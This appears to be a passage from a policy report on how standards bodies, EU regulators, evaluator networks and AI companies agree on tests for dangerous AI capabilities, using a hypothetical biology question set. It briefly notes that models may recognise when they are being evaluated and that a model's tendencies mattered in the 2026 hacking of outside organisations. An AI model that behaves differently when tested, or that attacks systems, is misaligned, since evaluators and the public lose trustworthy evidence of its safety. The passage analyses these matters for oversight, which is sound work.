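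| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating countries' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies can vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same as at the enquiry |

The experts in the working group act independently and not as national delegates, according to ISO. The chair can skip the committee stage if the experts already agree, and a draft that passes the enquiry without technical changes can go straight to publication.

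A draft can meet one of the two thresholds at the enquiry and miss the other. If all 45 participating countries vote and nobody else does, 30 votes in favour are two-thirds, but the 15 votes against are a third of the total, which is too many, so the draft fails. It would need 34 votes in favour to pass. If the 25 observing countries also vote for the draft, the 15 votes against are only 21 per cent of the 70 cast, and the support of 30 participating countries is enough for it to pass.

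The committee's leaders had to try to resolve sustained opposition earlier, but it has no special status in these votes. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments. A country whose only objection was that 70 was too lenient would have to put that objection in technical terms for its vote to count.

ISO's votes and comment periods alone take 38 weeks if each happens once. ISO used to let committees choose between tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months. Under rules that took effect on 5 October 2026, every project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, and ISO cancels projects that miss the deadline (ISO, 2026). A committee can also study a subject for up to 24 months before anyone formally proposes a document.

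The biology question set could therefore take six years to reach its final vote without breaking any rule. It could take longer if laboratories had to check that they all got the same results, because the rules don't count the time spent on that. This exception is sensible, since a score that depends on who runs the test is of little use to a regulator. But after six years the questions might well have reached saturation.

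A strict deadline may also affect what a document contains. If a committee agrees on the questions and the scoring but is still arguing about the limit in its third year, it can save the project by leaving the limit out.

### Documents that need less agreement

A committee that cannot resolve every technical issue in time, or whose draft fails a vote, can publish a technical specification while it keeps working towards full agreement. If there is a market need, it can also publish the working group's draft as a technical specification or as a publicly available specification, a similar interim document. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical specification on unwanted bias, which covers its sources, some statistical measures of it and ways to treat it.

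An interim document could get the tasks and scoring for the biology question set to developers years earlier. But a document published straight from the working group's draft skips the enquiry, in which every national body can vote. The committee might also still change it, so developers would have less reason to build their testing around it.

Until October 2026, outside organisations could also submit their own specifications, and there was a fast-track procedure. Roberts and Ziosi considered both routes still slow relative to AI development, and warned that the lighter scrutiny could let companies shape standards to suit themselves. For example, a group of developers could submit a question set on which all their models already scored below 70. The new rules replace both routes with a single adoption process.

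The Internet Engineering Task Force, whose protocols beat ISO's in the 1990s, uses a looser test called rough consensus. People take part as individuals and there are no formal votes. The chairs of a working group judge whether the group has dealt with the objections, sometimes after asking the people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. The group must consider every serious objection, but it can go ahead without satisfying the person who raised it. Opponents, however few or many, can hold up a popular proposal only if they have a sound objection that the group hasn't answered.

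Judging rough consensus is close to what an ISO chair does at the committee stage, but no national vote follows, so there is no result that anyone can count. A government that disliked the outcome could not point to how its country had voted, and might be less willing to write the document into law.

Rough consensus also worked well for the internet partly because engineers could settle many arguments by checking whether two programs exchanged data. No such check can settle whether the biology limit should be 70 or 60. Roberts and Ziosi reject replacing ISO and IEC with newer bodies of this kind because they think AI companies, unlike internet companies, have little reason to cooperate without outside pressure.

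### The European route

In the European Union, consensus standards can have legal effects. The AI Act sets essential requirements, which state the result a product must achieve and leave the method open. Article 15, for instance, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". High-risk systems include many used in medicine, education and law enforcement. (General-purpose models, including any that might help a weapon-maker, have separate duties and a voluntary code of practice.)

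The European Commission then asks CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write documents that fill in the detail. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the steps. The Commission's request lists the legal provisions that need support and sets target dates. A joint committee drafts the text and an annex that matches its requirements to provisions of the Act. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match, and national standards bodies then vote. The document becomes a harmonised standard if the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

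A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. It doesn't have to defend its own testing method in detail. The company can still choose another method, and it remains responsible for meeting the Act's requirements either way. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the strength of the presumption depends on the annex. If the annex links a clause only vaguely to the law, companies and regulators may end up in court over what complying with the clause proves.

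If the standards bodies refuse the request, deliver late or produce something inadequate, the Act also lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption. A company that doesn't follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission could act without waiting for the standards bodies to agree, but it would face the same disputes that had delayed them.

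Work on the European standards is well behind schedule. They were due by early 2025, before the AI Act took effect, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023). *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) found no adopted standards, guidelines or case law clarifying what level of accuracy is appropriate. The main document on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still a draft.

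Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Duties for AI in products that already had their own safety laws were due to apply from August 2027. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The delay spares companies from proving compliance before anyone has agreed how, but the people these systems assess must wait up to 16 months longer for the Act's protection. It also sets an awkward precedent by showing companies on drafting committees that slow agreement can postpone their legal duties. There is no evidence here that any company slowed the work for this reason, but legislators could remove the temptation by making common specifications automatic after a missed deadline.

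### What the agreed documents contain

Technical requirements can be extremely precise when people understand what they are measuring. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the US federal standard for child car seats is more than 18,000 words long and specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the crash dummies' clothes. By contrast, one planned European document on trustworthy AI was to include only "example metrics".

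*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a public database. ISO/IEC, the engineers' body IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union each had more than 50 entries. Schiff distinguishes process-based standards, which tell an organisation what steps to take, from outcome-based ones, which set a result to achieve. Many AI documents are process-based. Even those that deal with performance, such as ISO/IEC's reports on robustness and bias, often don't set precise numerical limits.

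This finding is less systematic than it sounds, because Schiff sorted the 517 entries by subject, type and issuing body but did not report how many contain a limit. The total also includes repeat versions and documents not yet drafted. The claim about missing limits therefore rests on examples, though studies of particular requirements support it.

#### Accuracy

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could come close to this score by telling everybody they were healthy. The invented figures below show the problem for 1,000 people, 20 of whom have melanoma.

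| Program | Melanomas found | Healthy people wrongly flagged | Share of all answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 of 20 | 100 | 89.9% |
| B | 14 of 20 | 10 | 98.4% |
| One that always answers "healthy" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98.0% |

Program A finds nearly every cancer but has the worst score. Whether it is better than program B depends on how many unnecessary examinations people would accept to find one melanoma early. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four such choices: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what result is good enough.

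They expect the European document to explain how a company should select, calculate and validate its accuracy metrics, and what it should record. They doubt it will settle those choices, because European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, uses of AI vary widely, and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates. This is a forecast about an unfinished draft, but existing international documents on software testing follow the same pattern. If the forecast is right, the company will have an agreed procedure to follow but will decide for itself how many missed melanomas are acceptable, and an enforcement agency applying an open-ended legal standard may later disagree.

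#### Robustness

Article 15 also requires robustness, which broadly means that a system should keep working when conditions change. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (*Lost in Vagueness*, 2025) argue that the requirement means little until somebody specifies what must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. A melanoma detector might have to find the same share of cancers when the lighting is poor or the patient's skin is darker than most in its training data. A self-driving car needs protection against people who try to fool its cameras, but such protection may hardly matter for a program that forecasts the spread of a virus.

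The Act gives no measures or limits for any of this. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the EU had adopted only one international document on the subject, an ISO/IEC technical report giving an overview of methods for assessing neural networks. ISO and IEC were preparing another with tests and measures, but it too covered only neural networks. The Commission had asked for sector-specific documents where appropriate, but most of the planned ones were general.

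#### Fairness

Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness in language models because it is well studied and disputed. They interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, or who work for competing bodies. One interviewee said that standards bodies traditionally decide what counts as a proper procedure and have little experience resolving ethical questions. An ISO/IEC report on bias, for instance, treats it as a special kind of accuracy problem and does not deal directly with fairness.

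An agreed number could also conflict with some national laws. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the most favoured group's. For example, if an employer hires 50 per cent of the men who apply, a rate for women below 40 per cent would fall short of that threshold. One interviewee said a system built to this rule would be illegal in the UK. That is one person's reading of the law, but such a conflict might lead a committee with members from both countries to settle for a list of possible measures.

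Fairness is even harder to measure in language models, because they mostly produce text rather than yes-or-no answers that someone can count. The interviews cannot show how common any of these views are, and Roberts and Ziosi do not present fairness as typical of every AI risk. As with fairness, people have to decide how much help with biological weapons is too much, but countries probably disagree less about whether such help is wrong.

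### Who takes part, and what it costs them

The subcommittee has 45 participating countries, which suggests wide agreement, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had been involved in. But Roberts and Ziosi heard that civil society groups, small companies and people from poorer countries were under-represented because participation requires so much time and money. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that well-paid experts spend 80 hours a week on standards for large technology companies, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

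Published documents cost money too, and the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that they refer readers to other paid documents. Standards bodies don't usually make current drafts public, so a charity with a small budget might have to pay membership fees before it could tell whether the biology question set was worth its attention.

Interviewees also said that countries in the Global South often abstained, and abstentions don't count. If 20 of the 45 participating countries abstained on the biology question set and no observers voted, 19 countries could approve it against the opposition of six, even though 19 is fewer than half of the participating countries.

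Large companies can have influence in several countries at once. Some interviewees said that multinational companies place experts on several national committees, each of which helps decide its country's vote. The experts are formally independent in the working group, but their employers pay for their time. Mueller and Yoo propose paying for under-represented groups to attend, which would help with the cost but would not give those groups a similar presence across countries.

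Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other leading AI companies were largely absent from the committee, because they had no tradition of standards work and their products do not depend on it. They take part instead in newer, faster bodies that write similar documents. So the committee may hear little from the companies with the most experience of testing the most capable models, and much more from established technology companies.

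Bringing in more people also slows the work. Some interviewees said that newcomers who could not attend regularly had reopened questions the group had nearly settled. Paying people to take part throughout a project might reduce this problem, because the same people could stay until the end. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and people from the Global South, but they found few examples of such grants.

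### What agreed procedures can still do

Bisconti and Galisai accept that a general document cannot set limits for every use of AI. A rate of missed cases that would be acceptable in content moderation could be disastrous in medicine. They argue that general documents should define the kinds of test and the form of the evidence, and that separate profiles for each sector should set the limits.

A general document could require every company selling a melanoma program to report the share of cancers found and the share of healthy people wrongly flagged. If the maker of program B advertised 98.4 per cent accuracy, it would also have to disclose that the program missed six of 20 melanomas. A profile for clinical use might then require a program to find at least 95 per cent of melanomas. An assessor could compare A with B before doctors had agreed on that threshold.

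The general document could also require companies to report uncertainty. Program A found 95 per cent of the melanomas, but the test included only 20, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to nearly 100 per cent. Because the same AI model can give different answers to the same question, Bisconti and Galisai propose counting a test as reproducible if the measured result stays stable under controlled changes, even if the individual answers vary. Two laboratories could then check each other's work without obtaining identical outputs.

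These would make assessment more predictable, since a company would at least know what evidence an assessor wanted, but the benefit depends on companies doing the work in good faith. Schiff warns that process-based documents can encourage box-ticking and that outcome-based ones can be gamed. A company could follow every step, report a poor result in the correct format, and still release the system if no profile or regulator had set a limit.

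The profiles might also not contain limits. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that two more specific European documents are under way, on accuracy in image and language tasks, and expect these to leave the difficult choices open as well. That is only weak evidence against sector profiles, because "language tasks" include everything from translation to medical advice. A committee of skin specialists might agree on a limit much more easily. But it would need its own procedure, and if it started only after the general document was finished, the two three-year projects would take six years.

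Tamponi and colleagues propose adding a repository of tests and good practice that companies could consult and extend as they learned. It could change faster than a document that needs a vote, but companies might pick whichever test suited them unless someone controlled its contents.

Roberts and Ziosi propose a similar division of labour between institutions. ISO and IEC would focus on well-established problems and on general procedures, which change slowly. Government AI institutes and industry consortia would write the detailed tests for newer risks. MLCommons, a consortium that produces safety benchmarks, already has a formal link with the ISO/IEC committees, but the government institutes' links to them appeared weak.

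This plan would make better use of the people who know how to test advanced models, but it would also move the choice between 70 and 60 out of the formal process and into a smaller group. That would strengthen Abdu and Jacobs's worry, because a test written without broad agreement would gain authority from the consensus standard above it. ISO and IEC could limit this by requiring the group to publish its objections and reasons with the test.

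Supporters of procedural documents also have to show that comparable evidence makes AI systems safer. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) points out that there is no shared method for measuring whether AI standards achieve their goals of innovation and trust. Few of the joint subcommittee's projects have covered measurement, and none has covered how to measure AI systems' effects on society after release. Researchers could compare companies that adopted a document early with similar ones that adopted it late, but they would need adoption records, and Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset of them.

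Sector profiles would probably help less with the biology question set than with a melanoma detector. Doctors and medical regulators already argue about acceptable error rates and can learn from patients' outcomes, but biologists have no such practice to guide them in judging how much an answer would help someone make a weapon.

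## What evaluators have agreed on so far, and what they left out

Evaluators have also sought agreement outside the formal standards bodies, where they can work faster. In 2026 a project called Evals-Consensus surveyed specialists about good evaluation practice, and a network of government AI institutes published a list of shared principles in February and a best-practice document in July. People in the field agree fairly widely on how to report a test, but much less on what to test or what a result means.

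### The Evals-Consensus survey

Evals-Consensus used a Delphi study, in which experts rate proposals anonymously, see how the rest of the group answered, and rate them again. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one. The later rounds show whether a disagreement came from a misunderstanding or persists after people see each other's answers.

The organisers drew on the systematic review in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers published evaluation practices. Two reviewers worked on every step and asked other experts for comments. They still acknowledged relying on subjective judgement, and said that by favouring highly cited work they might have neglected newer or less popular views.

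According to a summary on social media, 121 people from laboratories, auditing organisations, universities and government bodies took part in two rounds. They accepted 27 of 32 practices and 73 of 109 more detailed sub-items. These figures are provisional. ALTER (2026), an Israeli research organisation that lent a staff member to the project, wrote mid-year that the survey was complete but the results paper was still being written.

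If these figures match the paper, the experts accepted 84 per cent of the practices but only 67 per cent of the sub-items. That would make sense if agreement gets harder as requirements get more specific. Nearly everyone can accept that evaluators should report how they got the best performance out of a model, but fewer would accept a minimum number of hours for doing so.

The high rate of agreement on the practices is also less impressive than it looks, because the candidate practices came largely from advice researchers had already published. The organisers would probably have found much less agreement if they had asked the same people whether 70 was the right limit for the biology questions, or whether a question set should decide a release at all.

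### How low a bar of 50 per cent is

The summary gives a consensus threshold as low as 50 per cent. If all 121 participants rated a practice, agreement from 61 would be enough for consensus, even if the other 60 disagreed. An 80 per cent threshold would require 97.

Other Delphi studies have usually required more agreement. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), which sets out how to report studies of publication records, accepted an item only if 80 per cent of its ratings were 7, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale. It notes that researchers commonly use a 75 per cent threshold. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), a panel that began with 60 experts kept only the best practices that more than 80 per cent of respondents supported.

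*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, used an even stricter definition of consensus. At least 90 per cent of the answers on a five-point scale had to fall within one point of the median, and more than 60 per cent had to be exactly on it. The questions included who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for dealing with them.

These bars are not directly comparable, because the strength of support also depends on what people are agreeing to. Half of a group calling a practice essential may be stronger support than 80 per cent calling it useful. But most people would be surprised that a field had reached consensus on something nearly half of its experts rejected. If the results paper included the percentage for each practice, readers could see how many of the 27 would meet a bar of 80 per cent, which would largely solve this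 problem.

An overall percentage can also hide a division between groups. If 60 of the 121 participants were academics who all supported a practice, they would need only one more vote for a majority of 61, even if every other auditor, laboratory employee and government official opposed it. Requiring a majority in every group, as Mueller and Yoo want for standards committees, would prevent this but would give each group a veto.

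### Who took part, and what their agreement can prove

*2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*, a newsletter for researchers, announced the project and invited readers to propose themselves as participants on the website, so the participants were not a random sample of evaluators. People who volunteer for a project about shared practices probably favour them more than their colleagues do, which would raise the acceptance rate.

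The newsletter also described the study as, in effect, a pre-registered protocol. Fixing the methods in advance helps with a different problem, because it gives organisers less freedom to redefine consensus after seeing the ratings.

Evals-Consensus published its guidance with a public statement, and *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* took the signatures of individuals and organisations from around the world as a sign of support across sectors. The signatures show that the guidance has supporters in several places. But people who disagree with such a statement usually don't sign it, so nobody can count them.

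The 27 practices are what these specialists recommend, but agreement among experts does not show that the practices work. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger", and that papers using the method fail most often by presenting consensus as if it showed effectiveness. To learn whether the practices help identify dangerous models, someone would have to compare evaluations that followed them with evaluations that did not.

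### Why a pilot run could be controversial

The groups did not reach consensus on five practices. According to the summary, they were divided over piloting (trying out an evaluation on a small scale) and over checking that an evaluation is ready before the full run.

Both sound sensible, and the division may have more to do with working conditions than with principle. A laboratory can run a pilot on its own model whenever it likes. An outside auditor with four days of access, as SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model, would give up a quarter of its time for a one-day pilot. A government body that expects to defend its findings in public might want a formal readiness check, while an academic with a small budget might see the same check as paperwork. This is speculation about motives, but it suggests that longer access would remove some of the disagreement even if no one's scientific views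 changed.

The type of test probably matters too. The government institutes' best-practice document, which covers automated tests, recommends starting with small runs on part of the data to catch errors. Such a run may take only minutes, but piloting a laboratory trial with novices would require people, equipment and ethical approval.

### Eight areas of consensus

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) consists of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Members met companies and researchers in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight areas of consensus from those discussions and the members' other work. The last column below shows how they apply to the biology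 question set.

| Area of consensus | What evaluators should do | What they could still dispute about the biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Decide beforehand what the evaluation is for, and report it | Whether the aim is to measure knowledge or danger |
| Transparency and reproducibility | Explain methods and choices so that others could, in principle, repeat the work | How much to reveal when the details could help a weapon-maker |
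| Settings that suit the purpose | Test either the model's best performance or its performance in expected use | How much effort to spend on drawing out its best performance |
| Quality assurance | Check for serious problems, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short | Which problems make a score unusable |
| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation individually | How to combine several results into one verdict |
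| Understandable headlines | Make the main findings clear to non-specialists | Whether to call a score of 61 reassuring |
| Validity | Include uncertainty estimates and make conditions realistic | How well written answers predict success in a laboratory |
| Languages and cultures | Consider how performance and safeguards vary | Which languages to test |

The principles on transparency, separate reporting and understandable headlines are entirely about communication, and the principle on objectives is partly about it. The principles about running a test are looser. For example, an evaluator can satisfy the principle on languages by considering which languages to test in and then testing only in English.

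The list is still useful, because evaluators often don't do these things. For example, the institutes call uncertainty estimates critical, yet few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had them. *Evaluation Cards* likewise finds that organisations produce results on a large scale but report them inconsistently. Its data contain 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. If each result is one model's score on one benchmark, they cover less than 3 per cent of the possible pairs. Many of the missing pairs would make no sense, such as an image test for a model that only reads text, but the gaps make it hard to compare models even if the scores mean the same thing.

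NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary". The consensus also doesn't meet the ISO/IEC definition, which requires a procedure for handling sustained opposition. The companies and researchers in San Diego could contribute to the discussion, but the network's members wrote the list of consensus areas.

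### Five questions left open

The same UK AISI post lists five questions that the discussions raised but did not settle:

- whether evaluations should use risk models
- what evaluators should do first when they lack time, people or money
- what information they should share and what they should keep secret
- how flexible a template for reports should be
- how to test whole AI systems, including their tools, as well as the models inside them

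The question about risk models is the most fundamental, because for dangerous capabilities every step from test to decision depends on the risk model. Without one, an assessor who sees a score of 61 on the biology questions can't say which stage of making a weapon it is relevant to, or whom the model would help.

The participants reasonably pointed out that many evaluations don't measure risk at all. A company choosing a model to summarise invoices, for example, doesn't need a risk model. The network could have agreed that evaluations of dangerous capabilities need one, but its list doesn't include even that narrower principle.

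By July, members had published their own answers to some of the questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three of these answers. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish what decision their work will inform and what result would change it, then begin with light tests and go deeper only if they find something. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold sensitive material such as datasets on biological weapons or methods for getting around a model's safeguards. Singapore's institute discusses how to build realistic tests for whole systems.

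The French advice would be much better than running every available benchmark. If a company would add the same safeguards whether its model scored 61 or 74 on the biology questions, running them is not worth its time. But a light test is a good filter only if it usually catches dangerous models. A model that knows little textbook biology but is very good at correcting failed experiments would pass the light test, and nobody would test it further.

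These posts also give individual institutes' answers. The network's members agreed that the questions were open, but they have not jointly adopted the French, Canadian or Singaporean answer.

### What the July document asks evaluators to do

The best-practice document turns some of the February principles into instructions for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, who want to use existing evaluations.

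Some of the advice in NAAIMES is quite precise. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until a model does well on a set of questions will overestimate how well it would do on new ones. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, roughly 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score.

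This is sound practice, but it would make the limit of 70 harder to apply. Suppose the biology test has 200 questions, and an evaluator uses 4 for experiments, 150 for adjustments and 46 for the final score. If the model answers 28 of the 46 correctly, it scores 61 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 47 to 74 per cent, so the regulator couldn't tell whether it was under the limit. If it answered 122 of all 200 correctly, it would also score 61 per cent, but the plausible range would be about 54 to 67 per cent, which is below the limit. The document says that its percentages are only a rule of thumb, so an evaluator could use fewer questions for adjustments, but it would be better to write more questions.

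The document also states that evaluators comparing models should always use the same scoring criteria, but whether they should use the same prompts depends on their purpose. If they want to know the most that each model can do, a prompt that works well for one model and poorly for another would give a misleading comparison. Two regulators could therefore both follow the document, use different prompts, and get different scores from the same model.

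Refusals show why the instructions about records matter. Suppose a model refuses 60 of the 200 biology questions and answers 122 of the other 140 correctly. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 61 per cent, which is under the limit. If only attempted questions count, it scores 87 per cent, which is far over. NAAIMES tells evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on and to justify the choice, so a reader of the report could see what had happened even if the headline score was 61 per cent.

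If a model says it thinks it is being evaluated, the evaluator should report this and discuss how it might affect the result. The document does not say when an evaluator should discard a score because of such remarks. It also notes that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that measuring this is an unsolved research problem.

### What the July document leaves out

The exclusions are broad. The document does not cover how to interpret results or how to build new evaluations. It also omits:

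- tests of how well safeguards resist attack
- tests of AI agents
- assessments that depend on specialist expertise
- tests of propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave
- human uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, a newer field

For biological weapons, the most important exclusion is the interpretation of results. An evaluator who followed every instruction could produce a careful, repeatable score of 61 and still have no guidance on whether it was a reason to release the model. The next most important is human uplift studies, which are the most direct way to find out whether a novice gets significant help. The exclusion of expert assessment also matters, because somebody has to judge whether a model's advice would work.

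For cyber attacks, the biggest gap is probably in testing models as agents. A multiple-choice exam on computer security gives little evidence of whether a model can carry out a long attack on a corporate network, in which it has to choose tools, run them and recover from mistakes. The hacking of outside organisations in the summer of 2026 showed that a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, matter here too.

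Testing safeguards is important in both fields. If a developer admits that its model can provide dangerous biological information but says that a filter keeps this from the public, the case for release depends on the filter. An automated biology test run with the filter on can show whether it stops ordinary questions, but not whether a determined user could get round it in an afternoon.

The restriction to existing evaluations is easier to overlook. A document about choosing among existing tests is little help to evaluators of dangerous capabilities, who often have to write new questions because developers may have trained on the public ones and because the best questions may be too sensitive to publish.

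The omissions don't show that the institutes disagree about those subjects. They chose automated tests partly because new evaluators are likely to start with them. In the document, they refer readers to existing guidance on agents and uplift studies, and suggest combining several kinds of evaluation. They also warn that automation favours abilities that a machine can easily score, so evaluators may end up measuring a convenient substitute for what they care about. Supporters of wider criteria make much the same objection to agreed tests.

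But a regulator in a hurry might miss the warning. If a company reports that it evaluated its model "in line with international best practice", the claim could be true of the biology questions without covering novices, agents or filters.

### The document's dependence on a draft

The network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, the US institute's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, for much of the detail. In February 2026 NIST said it had recently released a draft of this guidance for public comment, and the network's July document still linked to the initial public draft. The July document is meant to complement AI 800-2 by giving outside evaluators more specific help on subjects such as elicitation.

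This saved the network from repeating work, but it leaves the agreement somewhat unstable. If NIST revised its draft in response to comments, the detailed advice behind the international document would change without a decision by the other nine members. Even if they were happy with the changes, a developer that wanted to know what an assessor expected would have to check which version the assessor was using.

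The arrangement also gives the United States considerable influence over the details. NIST says that the preliminary consensus reflects many of its AI centre's efforts. That may only mean that the centre did good work early, but it does show that participants in an informal process can shape the result by bringing a draft.

### Why reporting is easier to agree on

Other groups of evaluators have reached similar agreements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that reports document the system version, the task, the elicitation procedure, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. Asking for these assumptions is close to asking for a risk model, but an evaluator can comply by stating any assumptions, including bad ones.

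In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They agreed that evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The letter leaves the choice of tests to the evaluators. It asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ, so the signatories evidently expect evaluators with the same access to disagree.

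Reporting rules are easier to agree on than score limits because they commit people to little. A company that thinks a score of 74 is harmless and a critic who thinks it is alarming can both accept that the report should name the model version and the number of questions, since each expects the extra information to help their case. Nobody has to delay a product because of a reporting rule, but a limit of 70 would stop some models, and companies can usually guess whether theirs would be among them.

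There is also a scientific reason why researchers would be wrong to agree on a single decisive test now, even if regulators might like one. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it remains unclear what makes an evaluation good and what needs evaluating. They add that a result at one level may not carry over to another, since an agent can perform well in the laboratory and then run into limits in actual use.

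Evaluators have begun to work on how to interpret results. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a group that wants to make biological evaluations comparable across organisations and countries, and to identify good ways of using the findings in decisions about safeguards and release. It separates what an evaluation tests from what its findings can establish. For example, a score of 61 may support a conclusion about the model's written knowledge, but not about how well a filter works or how much a novice would improve. If all evaluators accepted that distinction, companies would find it harder to present an exam result as proof of safety, though the group would still have to say what evidence is enough.

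### Whether this is a normal first stage

Defenders of agreed tests can reply that this is normal progress for a young field. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that in most scientific and engineering fields, exploratory research similarly turns into rigorous standards that can support industry norms and laws. On this view, evaluators were sensible to begin with reporting because everything else depends on it.

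The speed of the government institutes' work supports the reply. They went from a meeting in December to a detailed document in July, while an ISO project can take three years to reach its final vote. The comparison is a little generous to the network, since its document is narrower, didn't go through a vote of national standards bodies and isn't binding. UK AISI says the network will next align on further practices, especially for agents, which would fill one of the most serious gaps.

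Common reporting could also produce the evidence for later agreements. Suppose ten developers ran the biology questions, tested their models in trials with novices, and all reported their settings in the same way. Researchers could then see whether models with higher scores on the questions gave novices more help. The results would give a committee good reason either to rely on the questions, which are cheaper to run than the trials, or to drop them.

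This process should settle many factual disputes, but some disagreements are not about facts. Suppose the pooled trials showed that a model scoring 70 typically raises a novice's chance of completing a difficult laboratory task from 2 per cent to 4 per cent. One biologist could call this a small change because 96 per cent of novices still fail, while another could point out that the model had doubled the number who succeed. Better reporting would let them argue about the same figures, but someone with authority would still have to decide how much extra risk the public should bear, because surveying evaluators cannot settle that question.

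Apollo Research also points out that people who lack confidence in an evaluation's rigour will lack confidence in its results, which makes the results unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. Developers already make such decisions each time they release a more capable model. If the field is at an early stage, its agreed tests may deserve more weight in a few years than they do today, and regulators need some other basis for judgement in the meantime.

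## How frameworks for dangerous capabilities choose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written their own framework that describes dangerous abilities in broad terms, and senior people inside each company decide whether a model has them. If one of the three ran the biology questions and its model scored 74, the score would be only one of several pieces of evidence in that decision.

### The three current texts

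Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The table paraphrases the parts of all three that cover biological and chemical weapons and cyber attacks.

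| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "High": gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
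| Weapons, higher level | Can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering without human help | Gives the same actors enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyber attacks | No threshold | "High": removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them. "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
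| Tests named in advance | None | Kinds of test, but no fixed list or pass mark | "Early warning evaluations", with alert levels that the company sets |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | "The appropriate governance function" |
| What follows | Lower level: filters, access controls and security. Higher level: the same protections for more uses, and advice to policymakers | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: no further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | A review of the remaining risk before release; at the higher weapons level and the cyber level, also a written safety case |

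All three companies have chosen wider criteria over agreed tests. Google's alert levels come closest to the limit of 70, because they are meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. But if a model reaches an alert level and Google judges that the model is still far from the real threshold, Google may update the alert level. That is reasonable if the level was too cautious, but it means the company decides whether the level was set correctly after its own model has reached it. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, considers it an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

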